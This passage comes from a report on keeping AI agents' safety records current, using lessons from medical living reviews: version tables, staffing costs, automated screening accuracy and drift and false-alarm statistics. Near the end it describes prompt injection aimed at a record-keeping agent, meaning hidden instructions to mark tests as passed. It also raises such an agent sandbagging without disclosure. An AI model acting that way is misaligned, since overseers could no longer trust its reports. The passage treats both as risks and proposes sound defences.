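| Travel bookings | 194 of 200 correct | Same; 49 of 50 correct in a repeat sample | 10 September | 29 October |
| Incidents with similar agents | Not found | Not found | No change | 30 October |
| Security test by an outside firm | Confirmed absent | Confirmed absent | No change | 30 October |
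| Overall judgement | Acceptable for mail and travel | Also acceptable for payments, if finance staff review the automatic ones daily | 2 November | 2 November |

The first six rows identify the configuration. Staff ran the payment tests on a copy of the agent before the tool went live, so they also had to make sure that the copy matched the agent they deployed. The company holds the system prompt, tool descriptions and permission settings, so it can compute a hash of those files when it tests the copy and compare it with the hash of the deployed files. It cannot do this for the provider's model, so "checked" in the model's row means only that staff read the version name that the provider's API returned. The full entry should make this clear.

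With only one date, an entry that hasn't changed recently can look neglected, and the two date columns prevent this common misunderstanding. The system prompt last changed on 3 September, but a check on 2 November confirmed that the entry was still right. Putting a single new date on the whole document can cause the opposite mistake, because readers will assume that somebody has checked every line.

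Checking a test result can mean repeating the test or only judging that the old result still applies. The travel entry shows which staff did by listing the old result and the smaller repeat sample separately. If staff had not repeated any of the test, the entry should have read "carried over without a new test".

"Not found" means that somebody searched and found nothing, and the entry should list where and when they looked. "Confirmed absent" means that someone in a position to know has confirmed that the thing does not exist. Here, the company's head of security confirmed that nobody had commissioned an outside test. Fields that nobody has looked into need a third value, "not checked". Many developers in the AI Agent Index disclosed no internal safety results, but they may well have had some. *Silent Updates* similarly interprets a zero as a lack of public evidence, not as proof that a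 company lacks the practice.

How much "not found" is worth depends on the search. If staff think beforehand that a relevant incident report exists with probability p, and their search would find an existing report with probability s, then the probability that one exists after an empty search is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If the probability starts at 50 per cent, a thorough search that would find 80 per cent of such reports lowers it to 17 per cent when it finds none, while a quick search that would find 30 per cent of them lowers it only to 41 per cent.

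When version 7 is published, version 6 should stay online at its own permanent address, unaltered except for a notice at the top that links to version 7. A second address should always lead to the latest version. Each version should state when its configuration came into use and when it went out of use, so that investigators can match an incident to the right version. The publication date may differ from both of these dates.

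If the payment tool causes trouble and the company disconnects it, the keeper should publish version 8 rather than restore version 6. The agent may look the same as it did in October, but it has since stored suppliers' bank details in its memory, and the version history has to keep the record of the weeks when it could pay invoices.

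## Who keeps the records, and what does it cost?

To keep the office agent's record up to date, people have to notice changes, run tests and decide what the results mean. Hardly anyone has published how much time or money this work takes for an AI agent. Medicine has some figures for living reviews, mostly in hours.

### What the pilot reviews cost

Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, followed six pilot teams, three at Cochrane and three elsewhere. They interviewed 27 people up to three times each and asked the teams over ten months how long the work took. The reviews' topics ranged from blood thinners for people with cancer to the neurological effects of the Zika virus.

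Two to four authors maintained each review. Five of the six reviews had some money for staff, in several cases for a part-time research assistant. The sixth, on delayed antibiotics for respiratory infections, had none, and was also the only one to find no new studies during the pilot.

| Monthly work on one review | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Citations screened | 3 | 300 |
| Author team's time | 5 minutes | 32 hours |
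| Information specialist's time (Cochrane only) | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| Managing editor's time (Cochrane only) | None | 3.5 hours |

These amounts are modest. Even if one review had reached all the highest figures in the same month, the total would have been about 42 hours, roughly one person's working week. But only one of the six teams republished its full review during the pilot, so the figures mostly cover surveillance. A team that often publishes new versions would need more time. The teams also reported their own hours, and they had volunteered to try a new idea and had unusually good support.

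More frequent searching adds work. One information specialist told Millard and colleagues that searching for an ordinary update takes one to five days every two years. For a living review, the same person spent a morning each month searching, plus time sorting the alerts that arrived in between. Over two years, the monthly searches alone add up to 24 mornings, or twelve working days, which is at least twice as long as the search for an ordinary update. Review authors hoped to save time later by screening small batches and staying familiar with the topic, but Millard and colleagues did not measure whether they did.

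Many participants found the endlessness of the work harder than the hours it took. "It is a job that never ends," one Cochrane author said. Another described running the monthly search, answering comments and adding new findings all at once. An information specialist asked what would happen when a key team member went on leave. Almost everyone thought living reviews would need continued funding and support to last, and Cochrane's teams later lost both funding and commitment.

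### The roles a team needs

The Cochrane teams each had an information specialist, usually a librarian trained in designing and running searches, and they described searching as the easiest part of the work. The other teams ran their own searches and found them a heavy burden. Some of this difference is probably due to the topics, because searches for observational studies return more irrelevant results than searches for randomised trials. But having someone else deliver a clean list of new studies clearly helped, and one author called it "the major enabler".

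For its pilots, Cochrane also employed a coordinator who answered questions, chased deadlines and connected the authors with editors. Participants valued this help so much that they worried about what would happen when the pilots ended.

Large reviews need programmers and extra readers too. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* describes a review of COVID-19 infections without symptoms, run by a core team of seven, mostly at the University of Bern. A search in June 2020 returned 688 records, and the next one, in February 2021, returned 4,213. The team could not keep up, so from April 2021 it recruited twenty volunteers with experience of systematic reviews, who each promised at least three hours a month. Their combined minimum of 60 hours a month was nearly twice what any author team in the Cochrane evaluation worked in its busiest month. The core team had to train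 the volunteers, and it had also narrowed the review's scope by excluding small studies of single families and studies of hospital patients.

For an agent record, the information specialist's job goes to someone who checks the configuration, the provider's release notes and new incident reports, with a deputy to cover holidays. Testers replace the authors who screen studies and extract data. People who know the agent's work, such as finance staff who would recognise a fake invoice, replace the panel of doctors. Somebody who isn't responsible for the release date should approve each version, for the same reason that authors don't peer-review their own papers.

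### Two programmes that updated often

Australia's COVID-19 guidelines had the money and staff for frequent updates. A national taskforce of health organisations published the first version on 3 April 2020 and version 74 in May 2023. It published weekly for at least most of the first year. Turner, Elliott and colleagues (2022), in *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19*, evaluated the first five months. The paid staff grew from about six full-time posts to eleven. They supported seven panels of clinicians and other experts, and more than 200 people contributed. The national government, state governments and philanthropic organisations shared the cost.

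One information specialist, Steve McDonald, ran all the searches and did most of the screening for more than three years. *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance* (McDonald and Turner, 2024) describes how he went through the overnight database alerts, the preprint servers and the leading journals each morning, and posted a summary of new studies for the evidence team, which met at 9.30. This took about 15 hours a week in 2020 and 2021, and 3 hours a week in 2023.

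Eleven full-time posts at 38 hours a week make about 420 hours, so surveillance took less than 4 per cent of the paid time. The rest went on tasks such as appraising studies, preparing papers for the panels, drafting recommendations and running the organisation. The proportions are probably similar for an agent record, since noticing that somebody has connected a payment tool takes minutes, while testing whether the agent can use it safely takes days. An organisation that budgets only for monitoring will detect errors in its record quickly but have no staff to correct them.

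The taskforce had staffing problems despite its funding. It had borrowed many people from other employers for three to six months, and some left gaps in its skills when they had to go back. Five months in, some staff were still working until midnight. Contributors also questioned whether every panel had to meet weekly, and the taskforce later let some panels meet less often but still published every week.

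McDonald and Turner see a major advantage in having one experienced person run the surveillance from start to finish. That person was McDonald, who knew the evidence well enough to tell colleagues at once which new studies mattered. He is partly assessing his own job, and the arrangement left the guidelines heavily dependent on him. Still, the secondments caused the opposite problem, so the argument for continuity is fairly strong. A deputy who regularly does the work would reduce the risk of depending on one person.

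Federal funding stopped at the end of 2022. The taskforce cut its evidence team by two-thirds and convened the panels only when new evidence affected an existing recommendation. It switched from daily to weekly searches at the end of May 2023 and retired the guidelines in August. By then the main search for trials returned five or six new records a day, compared with 25 to 30 at the peak in 2021.

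The Pan American Health Organization used far fewer people to update its review of COVID-19 treatments. *Delivering rapid, up-to-date, high-quality evidence is feasible during health emergencies* (Izcovich, Peiris and colleagues, 2025) reports 48 updates between April 2020 and November 2023, about one every four weeks. The number of randomised trials in the review grew from 13, among the 44 studies in the first version, to 924.

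Six people wrote the article, five of them from the organisation. They could work at this speed partly because the sixth author's employer, the Epistemonikos Foundation in Chile, maintained a platform that gathered COVID-19 research from more than 40 sources. The team also took shortcuts. A single reviewer selected the full texts and extracted the data, and the team sometimes checked its risk-of-bias judgements against other reviews instead of asking a second reviewer. The updates had no formal peer review. Izcovich and colleagues compared their results with more traditional reviews and concluded that errors were infrequent and minor, although an outside check would be more convincing.

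They do not report a budget or the hours worked. The review belonged to the organisation's rapid response programme, so its ordinary staff budget presumably paid for much of the work. They also do not announce an end to the review. In 2025 they still described the November 2023 edition as the latest version, so a reader cannot tell whether the review has ended or is waiting for new evidence. The Australian taskforce, by contrast, said that it was no longer updating its guidelines.

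According to *Evidence synthesis in pandemic times to inform global guidance*, the World Health Organization's rapid review group recorded working 16,780 hours over 46 months, equivalent to a little over two people working full time. It produced 205 pieces of work, averaging 82 hours each, but only one was a major living review. The others included search strategies and lists of studies, so the average is a poor guide to how long it takes to keep something up to date.

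### A budget for the office agent

The same kind of estimate is possible for the office agent, using invented but plausible figures. Suppose somebody spends 15 minutes each working day, or about five hours a month, comparing the agent's configuration with its record and reading release notes and incident reports. Repeating a sample of the tests takes another four hours a month. Each material change requires 30 hours of testing, writing and approval, and there is one every two months, as assumed earlier.

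The average is then 24 hours a month, which is within the range that the pilot review teams reported, but the hours vary widely. A month without a change takes 9 hours, a month with one takes 39, and a month with two takes 69. If the company wants to finish the record before a change goes live, it has to fit most of that month's hours into a few days. One employee with 24 hours a month set aside could not do this. The company would need a monitor with regular hours and several testers whose managers have agreed to release them at short notice.

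The 30 hours per change is the most uncertain figure. A company that already tests its agent before every release would do much of this work anyway, so the record might add only a few hours of writing. A company that doesn't test would need the full 30 hours, though most of that time would go to testing.

### The AI Agent Index

Outside researchers cannot look up an agent's configuration or test results unless the developer publishes them. The AI Agent Index shows how much they can still document. Seven annotators filled in its 1,350 entries, 45 for each of 30 agents. Each annotator covered a category of fields for all the agents, so the same expert judged, for example, every product's safety information by the same standard.

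At least one other annotator checked every entry, and the team resolved 37 discrepancies by discussion. It also used a language model to look for mistakes. When it asked the companies for corrections, only 23 per cent responded at all, and four of those sent substantive comments. The previous year's index had a higher response rate, which Staufer and colleagues say is because it included agents from academic groups, who were more willing to reply.

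These checks make it unlikely that the annotators misread many public documents, but the checks don't establish whether the documents were accurate. A company that didn't respond may still have disagreed with its entry.

The larger problem was missing information. The annotators found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety fields, which cover matters such as safeguards, internal evaluations and outside testing. Across the whole index, 227 of 1,350 fields were empty, so well over half of the gaps concerned safety. Safety fields were empty most often for products that companies use to build their own agents (66 per cent), followed by browser agents (60 per cent) and chat products (44 per cent). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. According to the AI Agent Index (2025) website, only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published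 safety evaluation of the agent itself.

More staff would not have filled these gaps, because the information was not public. In medicine, much more is public. Izcovich and colleagues could assess 924 trials without working for any of the drug companies, because the results had been published. Medical reviewers have trouble with unpublished trials, but they seldom find that most of the safety evidence on a widely used treatment is unavailable.

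The project was probably cheap compared with the Australian guidelines. MATS, a research training programme for AI safety, paid stipends to two of the nine authors. The paper doesn't report how long the work took. If each entry took 20 minutes, including the second check, the total would be 450 hours. Repeating the work every month would require nearly three full-time workers. If the annotators instead spent two minutes checking each entry for changes, they would need 45 hours a month, plus time to research any changes.

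The researchers have promised to fix errors in the index and provide a form for reporting them, but these corrections apply to a snapshot of 31 December 2025 and don't track later changes to the agents. In June 2026 the website still showed the 2025 edition. At the rate of change assumed earlier, only about 5 per cent of agents would have gone six months without a material change, although many entries, such as the developer's name, would still be right.

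A new edition every year would help readers follow the market as a whole if the method stayed the same, but the 2025 edition has substantially different criteria and fields from the 2024 edition and covers fewer agents in more depth. These are sensible improvements, though they mean that readers cannot simply compare the two editions to see whether companies have become more open.

### Who should keep the record?

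A good record-keeper needs access to the agent, independence from the people who profit from it, and the ability to keep working for as long as the agent is in use. Developers have more access, while outside researchers are more independent. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, which could combine access with independence.

| Record-keeper | Access | Independence | Continuity |
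|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best for its own model and software, often poor for customers' set-ups | Weak, because it assesses its own product | Good while the product is important to the company |
| Outside researchers | Public documents and ordinary use of the product | Strong, though companies decide what to publish | Weak, because grants end and researchers change jobs |
| Embedded assessors | Internal information, within an agreed scope | Moderate, because they write their own reports but need the company's cooperation | Unknown, because the arrangements are new |

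In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. It likens them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

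In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are much better than those the annotators of the AI Agent Index had. An embedded assessor could see unpublished internal test results, or find out which version of a model the results describe. But the comparison with bank examiners is too generous in one respect, because bank examiners have legal powers and these assessors are there at the companies' invitation. An organisation that hopes to keep its access has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody at the company asks it to be. METR also works inside both companies, so any blind spot in its methods could affect both sets of reports.

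A narrow redaction in a maintained record does little harm if readers can see where it is. The assessor could mark the field "withheld at the company's request", so that nobody confuses it with "not found" or "confirmed absent". Delaying publication is a bigger problem because the agent may change in the meantime. If an agent has an average of 0.5 material changes a month, the probability of at least one change during a one-month delay is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent. An assessor that agrees to wait should at least publish a dated notice that an assessment is complete and which version it covers.

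It is too early to know whether embedded assessors will keep their reports up to date. If a team writes one thorough report and moves on to the next model, the report will go out of date, however good the team's access was. To maintain it, assessors would need to hear about each change in advance and have staff available to repeat the tests, much as the Australian taskforce had staff available to review new trials.

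Even an assessor with full access to a developer can examine only part of many agents. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot controls the software but can't anticipate every use. Customers choose the settings without being able to inspect the model. An assessor at OpenAI might know the model well but not know that a customer has let its agent act without approval.

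Several parties have to share the work for an agent of this kind. The model's provider can document the model and announce changes to it, and embedded assessors can check those claims. Outside researchers can compare products and point out what companies don't publish. The business that operates the agent should be responsible for the whole record, because it knows when somebody connects a new tool and can restrict the agent or switch it off if nobody has time to test the change.

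## Which parts of the work can be automated?

Software already does some of the work on living reviews, mostly in the early steps. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found 24 studies that used or developed such software, covering 34 tools. Eighteen tools helped with searching and screening, 20 with extracting data and judging bias, and 10 with synthesis. Only one, RobotReviewer LIVE, helped publish updates. Some tools did several jobs, so the numbers add up to more than 34.

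Nine of the studies reported sensitivity, the share of relevant items that a tool finds, and the average was 96 per cent. Song and colleagues calculated that average across different tasks, using the midpoint where a study gave a range. Precision, the share of selected items that are relevant, ranged from 0.2 to 100 per cent. The sample does not include teams that tried a tool, gave up and never wrote about it. The search for studies ended in April 2025, so all the results come from tools that are now fairly old.

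### Searching and screening

Research databases can rerun a saved query every night and email the new results, but writing a good query is harder. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) explore replacing the query with a language model that assesses every new record in the database.

Most published accuracy figures are for screening. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 790 references, 93 of them relevant, from a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. They gave the models the titles and abstracts in batches of different sizes and repeated each test ten times.

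Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, ran a larger test of otto-SR, their own system for screening studies, extracting data and judging bias. They compared it with graduate-level researchers, using the original reviews' decisions after full-text reading as the reference standard.

| Screener | Test | Relevant records found | Irrelevant records rejected |
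|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 100 records at a time | 790 records, one review | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 at a time | Same | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini, 100 at a time | Same | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-5 mini, 400 at a time | Same | 48% | 92% |
| otto-SR | 32,357 records, five reviews | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Graduate-level researchers | Same | 81.7% | 98.1% |

With 400 records, GPT-5 mini missed half of the relevant studies but still returned a complete, correctly formatted table. A program that checked only the format would have accepted the table, and errors in automated safety documentation could go unnoticed in the same way.

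Both reference standards have weaknesses. When GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted a Cochrane label in all ten runs, Fagerberg and colleagues asked two reviewers to decide which was right. The reviewers could see the models' answers, and all five labels they changed moved towards a model's answer. Earlier versions of the Cochrane review were also public before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen some of its decisions. Otto-SR's developers tested it themselves, and UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* notes that they have not released it, which makes the results hard for others to repeat. The system runs on models such as GPT-4.1, and newer ones would probably do better.

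The measured sensitivity of automated screening can depend heavily on which human decisions it is compared with. Natarajan and colleagues describe an older test in which GPT-4o found every study that the reviewers eventually included. Measured against the reviewers' first decisions, from titles and abstracts alone, its sensitivity ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across successive updates of the same living review. Finding the studies that are eventually included matters more than matching the first decisions, because many records that people pass at the first stage turn out to be irrelevant.

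Smaller and freely downloadable models have done worse in some reviews. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, which covered five reviews, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90 per cent of the relevant studies in each, but Qwen 2.5 found 77 to 89 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports that Llama 4 Scout found 80 per cent, which the researchers considered too low for it to exclude studies on its own.

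### Extraction and appraisal

The best-designed trial of data extraction used models that are now obsolete. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two processes within six reviews that were still in progress. In one, a version of Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person checked them. In the other, people did everything. Adjudicators judged 9,341 items from 63 studies without knowing which process had produced each answer.

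The AI-assisted process, in which a person checked the model's output, got 9.0 per cent of the items wrong, compared with 11.0 per cent for the human process. Major errors occurred in 2.5 and 2.7 per cent of items, respectively. AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study. These results don't show that the checker is unnecessary.

Missing items were the most common error in both processes. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found the same pattern in models working alone. What they extracted was usually correct, but they left out key information. Customised prompts raised the share they found by up to 15 per cent. Omissions are harder to spot than wrong numbers because nothing on the page looks odd, and the item missing from an agent record might be an entire tool.

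One way to catch errors is to use two models and have a person check the answers on which they disagree. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients and had them fill in 48 fields for each. Two medical students and a surgical resident had prepared the reference answers, and the resident graded the models without blinding. Both models were fully correct in 82 per cent of the 384 fields, and the whole job cost $3.22.

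The abstract also states that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1 per cent of the fields, but the detailed results add up to 339 fields, or 88 per cent. More importantly, 27 of the 342 answers the models agreed on were incomplete, and someone who checked only disagreements would have missed them.

Judging the risk of bias requires more interpretation, but otto-SR's judgements were also close to the reference standard. Using a standard tool for each type of study, Cao and colleagues report agreement of 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests, where 1 is perfect agreement.

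Cochrane is running a more independent comparison, testing AI tools against its usual method, in which two people do each task, on about 15 review updates. It started with two products, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and planned to have results in late 2026. The protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), covers screening, extraction and risk of bias. Gerald Gartlehner of the University for Continuing Education Krems leads the study, and the university says it will examine the types of error and their effects. That is useful because an accuracy score counts a wrong journal name and a wrong death count as one error each.

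### Synthesis and publication

Once the data are in a table, a computer can easily recalculate a meta-analysis. Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to redo and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 citations, in two days. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After two people checked its output, the new data made the result statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one.

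Once a review has a new estimate, somebody still has to decide what it means for patients, rewrite the conclusions and get them past editors. Song and colleagues found only one tool for publication, partly because their sample is old, and language models can now draft the text. But in July 2026 Natarajan and colleagues described publication as poorly automated. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development* found a similar gap in guidelines, where work on AI concentrates on producing the evidence and neglects planning, reporting and dissemination.

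Authors' responsibility for their reviews probably also slows automation here. In a joint position statement from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and two similar organisations, Flemyng and colleagues (2025) hold authors accountable for the content of a review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the findings. Authors therefore have a good reason to write the conclusions themselves, or at least to read them very carefully.

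### Monitoring an agent automatically

Ordinary programs can do much of the surveillance for an agent record without a language model. For the office agent, a program could hash the deployed prompts, tool descriptions and permission settings every hour and compare the result with the hash in the record. It could also log the version name that the model provider's API returns with each answer, though this would miss any update the provider made without changing the name.

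For public documents, a program can save a copy of each system card and release-notes page every day and pick out the sentences that have changed. A language model can then sort these by the part of the record they might affect. But the model can't rely on a standard layout. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in documentation for five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. Information on usage appeared under 97 of those names. The researchers recommend that developers also publish their documentation as structured data that programs can read.

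Software can check whether documents exist on a large scale. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, downloaded 1.58 million model cards from Hugging Face in 18 days and found that 753,881 models had no card. They compared the cards' headings and vocabulary with a draft documentation standard to keep the standard up to date, not the individual cards. Such a comparison can show that a card lacks a section on safety tests, but not whether an existing section is accurate.

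A company can also generate parts of the record from the files that configure the agent. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of similar mechanisms. In one approach, called compliance-as-code, engineers write legal and safety requirements as rules that a program can evaluate. The release software checks new versions against the rules, blocks any that fail, and can export the results as evidence for auditors. Many of the studies describe designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic use.

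For the office agent, software could fill in the tools, permissions and system prompt version. The company could also add a rule that blocks any release with a payment tool unless the record contains a test of the approval limit run since that tool last changed.

An entry generated from a configuration file can still be misleading. If the file sets a limit of €200 but the payment software checks each instalment separately, the entry will state the limit correctly but overstate how well it protects the company. The file also contains no information about how the model behaves.

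The status notice is the easiest thing to publish automatically. As soon as the hash of the deployed files stops matching the one on record, software can change the notice to "being updated", even before anyone has decided whether the files have changed in a way that matters.

### Rerunning a fixed set of tests

In the budget for the office agent, monitoring took five of the 24 hours a month and work on material changes took 15, so automating monitoring alone would save little. Automatic tests could save more. Staff would store a set of test requests with a dummy mailbox and bank account, and software would run the requests after every known change and on a fixed schedule, in case the provider has changed something without announcing it.

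Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for comparing the results. They sort the agent's responses into outcome types, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The drift statistic D is the probability that two consecutive versions produce different outcome types for the same request:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn at random from those the agent receives, and gₜ(x) is the outcome type that version t produces. Testers estimate D as the share of requests in the fixed set whose outcome type differs between versions.

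Suppose version 7 of the office agent differs from version 6 on 24 of 400 test requests, so the disagreement rate D is 6 per cent. In 12 cases the new version pays an invoice that the old one sent to a manager, and in the other 12 it does the opposite. The total number of payments is the same, so a monthly count would show no change, but D shows that somebody should look at 24 requests.

D misses any change within an outcome type. If both versions pay an invoice but the new one sends the money to the wrong supplier, that request adds nothing to D. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend scoring correctness separately. D also gives every request the same weight, so one unauthorised payment counts as much as one unnecessary question. And because D compares each version only with the one before it, ten releases in a row that each score 1 per cent could add up to a 10 per cent difference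 from the version that staff originally approved. Comparing each release with the approved version as well would reveal this.

Randomness causes the opposite problem, because it can make an unchanged agent look as if it has changed. If the agent produces its usual outcome for a request 98 per cent of the time and one alternative otherwise, two runs will differ with probability 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.9 per cent. On 400 requests, that is about 16 differences. Testers should therefore run each version twice while they still have access to it and treat the difference between the two runs as noise. Kaplan recommends much the same for other measures of drift.

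A fixed set of requests also becomes less useful with time. If staff wrote the requests before the agent could pay invoices, the set contains no invoices. Developers who see the same requests at every release may also tune the agent to them. Abbas and colleagues recommend adding a new set of requests that differ from the old ones. Their paper is a conceptual proposal, and they did not test D on a real system.

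### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov and colleagues automated a larger part of the work, scoring the public documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. For each topic, such as resistance to jailbreaks, their software writes search queries and collects passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models separately label the topic as covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. The software takes the majority label for each topic and combines these labels into a weighted score, in which safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45 per cent. People did the equivalent work for the AI Agent Index.

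The pipeline is cheap enough to run monthly or even daily, although the published results cover only one point in time. Mamirov and colleagues describe it as validated because it ran on many kinds of model and document, but they report no comparison with human coders, so readers cannot tell how often a label is wrong. They also refer to 23 subsections, while their scoring table lists 36.

A majority vote among the three models corrects only some errors. If each model mislabels 10 per cent of the topics and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8 per cent of topics (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But all three read the same search results. If the search misses the right document for 10 per cent of the topics, all three will probably label those topics "absent", and the vote won't correct the error. An "absent" label from this pipeline should therefore be recorded as "not found".

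Validating the pipeline properly would take fairly little work. Two people could search for and label a random sample of a few hundred topics without seeing the models' answers, then report the pipeline's error rate for each label.

### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a company with many agents logs 1,000 changes a month, including edits to prompts, new tool versions and corrected typos, and 20 of them are material. Its detector flags 95 per cent of the material changes (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 90 per cent of the rest (its specificity). Each month it would flag about 19 material changes and 98 that don't matter.

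The detector finds 19 of the 20 material changes. It also flags 10 per cent of the other 980 changes, which is 98 false alarms. Of its 117 alerts, 19 are correct, or about 16 per cent.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Material changes found | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 19 of 20 | 98 | 16% |
| 100% | 90% | 20 of 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 95% | 99% | 19 of 20 | about 10 | 66% |

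Making the detector more sensitive hardly changes the share of alerts that are correct, but making it more specific raises that share a lot. The keeper could, for example, have software discard typo corrections before they reach the detector, as long as it never discards edits to permissions.

The same arithmetic applies to medicine. One of the five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection* had 20 eligible studies among 3,966 records. A tool with otto-SR's accuracy would select about 102 of these records, of which 19 would be eligible. Reviewers accept the false positives because reading 102 records is much less work than reading 3,966. For the company, checking 117 alerts at 15 minutes each takes 29 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000 changes. So a detector can be worth having even if most of its alerts are false, as long as people keep reading them.

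The missed change is a more serious problem because it is hidden among 883 changes that raised no alert. Staff who checked 50 of those at random would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding it. A better way to measure sensitivity is to plant changes known to be material and count how many the detector catches. Even if it caught all of 20 planted changes, its true miss rate could still be up to about 14 per cent.

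People may also find it difficult to agree on which changes are material. When two researchers on the review by Nirujan and colleagues judged whether 455 papers met their criteria, their agreement was only 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A detector trained or tested on labels that inconsistent could not be much better than the labels.

### AI agents that keep records about AI agents

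A company could give the whole job to another AI agent, which would read the release notes, run the tests and write the new version. No published trial seems to have tested this for safety documentation, so the risks below are mostly inferred from how agents work.

If the record-keeping agent uses the same model as the office agent, the two may make the same mistakes. If the office agent takes a malicious email for a genuine invoice and pays it, the record-keeper may also take it for genuine and log the payment as correct. Using a model from another provider reduces this risk but doesn't seem to remove it, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had 27 incomplete answers in common.

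Attackers could also target the agent that keeps the record, because it has to read emails, logs and web pages that other people wrote. Any of these could contain a hidden instruction to mark a test as passed. The company can limit the damage by having the test software write scores straight into the record, where the agent can read them but not change them.

The record-keeper also needs its own record, because its model, prompts and tools change too. If the company upgrades the record-keeper's model and the office agent's model in the same week, staff can't tell from a new "acceptable" label whether the office agent has become safer or the record-keeper more lenient. They can find out by having the old and new record-keepers assess the same version of the office agent. Simple programs and people have to do the last check, because otherwise every checking agent would need another agent to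 check it.

An AI record-keeper might also work below its ability without disclosing it. A company that relies on one should therefore have staff regularly plant material changes without labelling them as tests, and have a person compare the record-keeper's reports with the list of planted changes.

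## How have living reviews failed in practice?

Software can do much of the searching and screening, but living reviews have also failed because money ran out, editors were slow or authors lost interest. The most detailed evidence comes from De Silva and colleagues, who examined all 25 living reviews on COVID-19 they found in the Cochrane Library in June 2023. The reviews covered treatments, prevention, diagnostic tests and one risk factor.

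Of the 25 reviews, 13 had no updates, eight had one, and four had more than one, with a maximum of four. The teams behind six reviews promised updates at fixed intervals of four to six months, but only the team reviewing blood clots in COVID-19 patients who use hormonal contraception kept to its schedule.

Some of the 13 may have been slow rather than abandoned. Nine of the 25 reviews first came out in 2022 or 2023, so they were at most 17 months old. When teams published updates, the median gap between versions was 410 days, though that is long enough for two updates even on a six-month schedule.

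### Checking the reviews against a list of trials

A year-old review is still up to date if nobody has published a relevant trial since. To find out which trials the reviews were missing, De Silva and colleagues used the list of randomised trials that the Australian taskforce had kept for its COVID-19 guidelines. The list did not cover vaccines, diagnostic tests or risk factors, so they could check only 16 of the reviews still in living mode.

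For each review, they looked for trials on the Australian list that the review's search should have found but the review did not list, even among its excluded studies. A preprint counted from the day it was posted. They left out trials that compared two drugs with each other or tested combinations, trials whose results were known only from media releases, and trials that had been retracted or whose data were in doubt. These exclusions make the estimate of missing trials more conservative.

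The reviews had included or excluded 118 of the 241 relevant trials and listed four as awaiting assessment. The other 119 were missing. Only one review was missing no trials, and the median review had five trials and was missing six.

| When the missing trial came out | Trials | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| After the latest version of the review | 69 | over 22,000 |
| Between the review's submission and its publication | 49 | over 14,000 |
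| Before the review's last search | 1 | 64 |

The searches worked well, missing only one small preprint (last row). The trials in the middle row are more troubling, because they appeared while a finished manuscript was waiting for publication. Authors could have listed them in the Cochrane review section for studies awaiting assessment, but the 16 reviews listed only four trials there in total.

The list was independent of the review teams but not of the people doing the checking, since Steve McDonald, who ran the searches for the Australian guidelines, is one of the study's three authors. That probably matters little, because the taskforce had compiled the list for another purpose. A bigger limitation is that the 119 trials were only potentially eligible. Nobody put them through each review's full screening, which some would probably have failed.

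### Why the teams stopped

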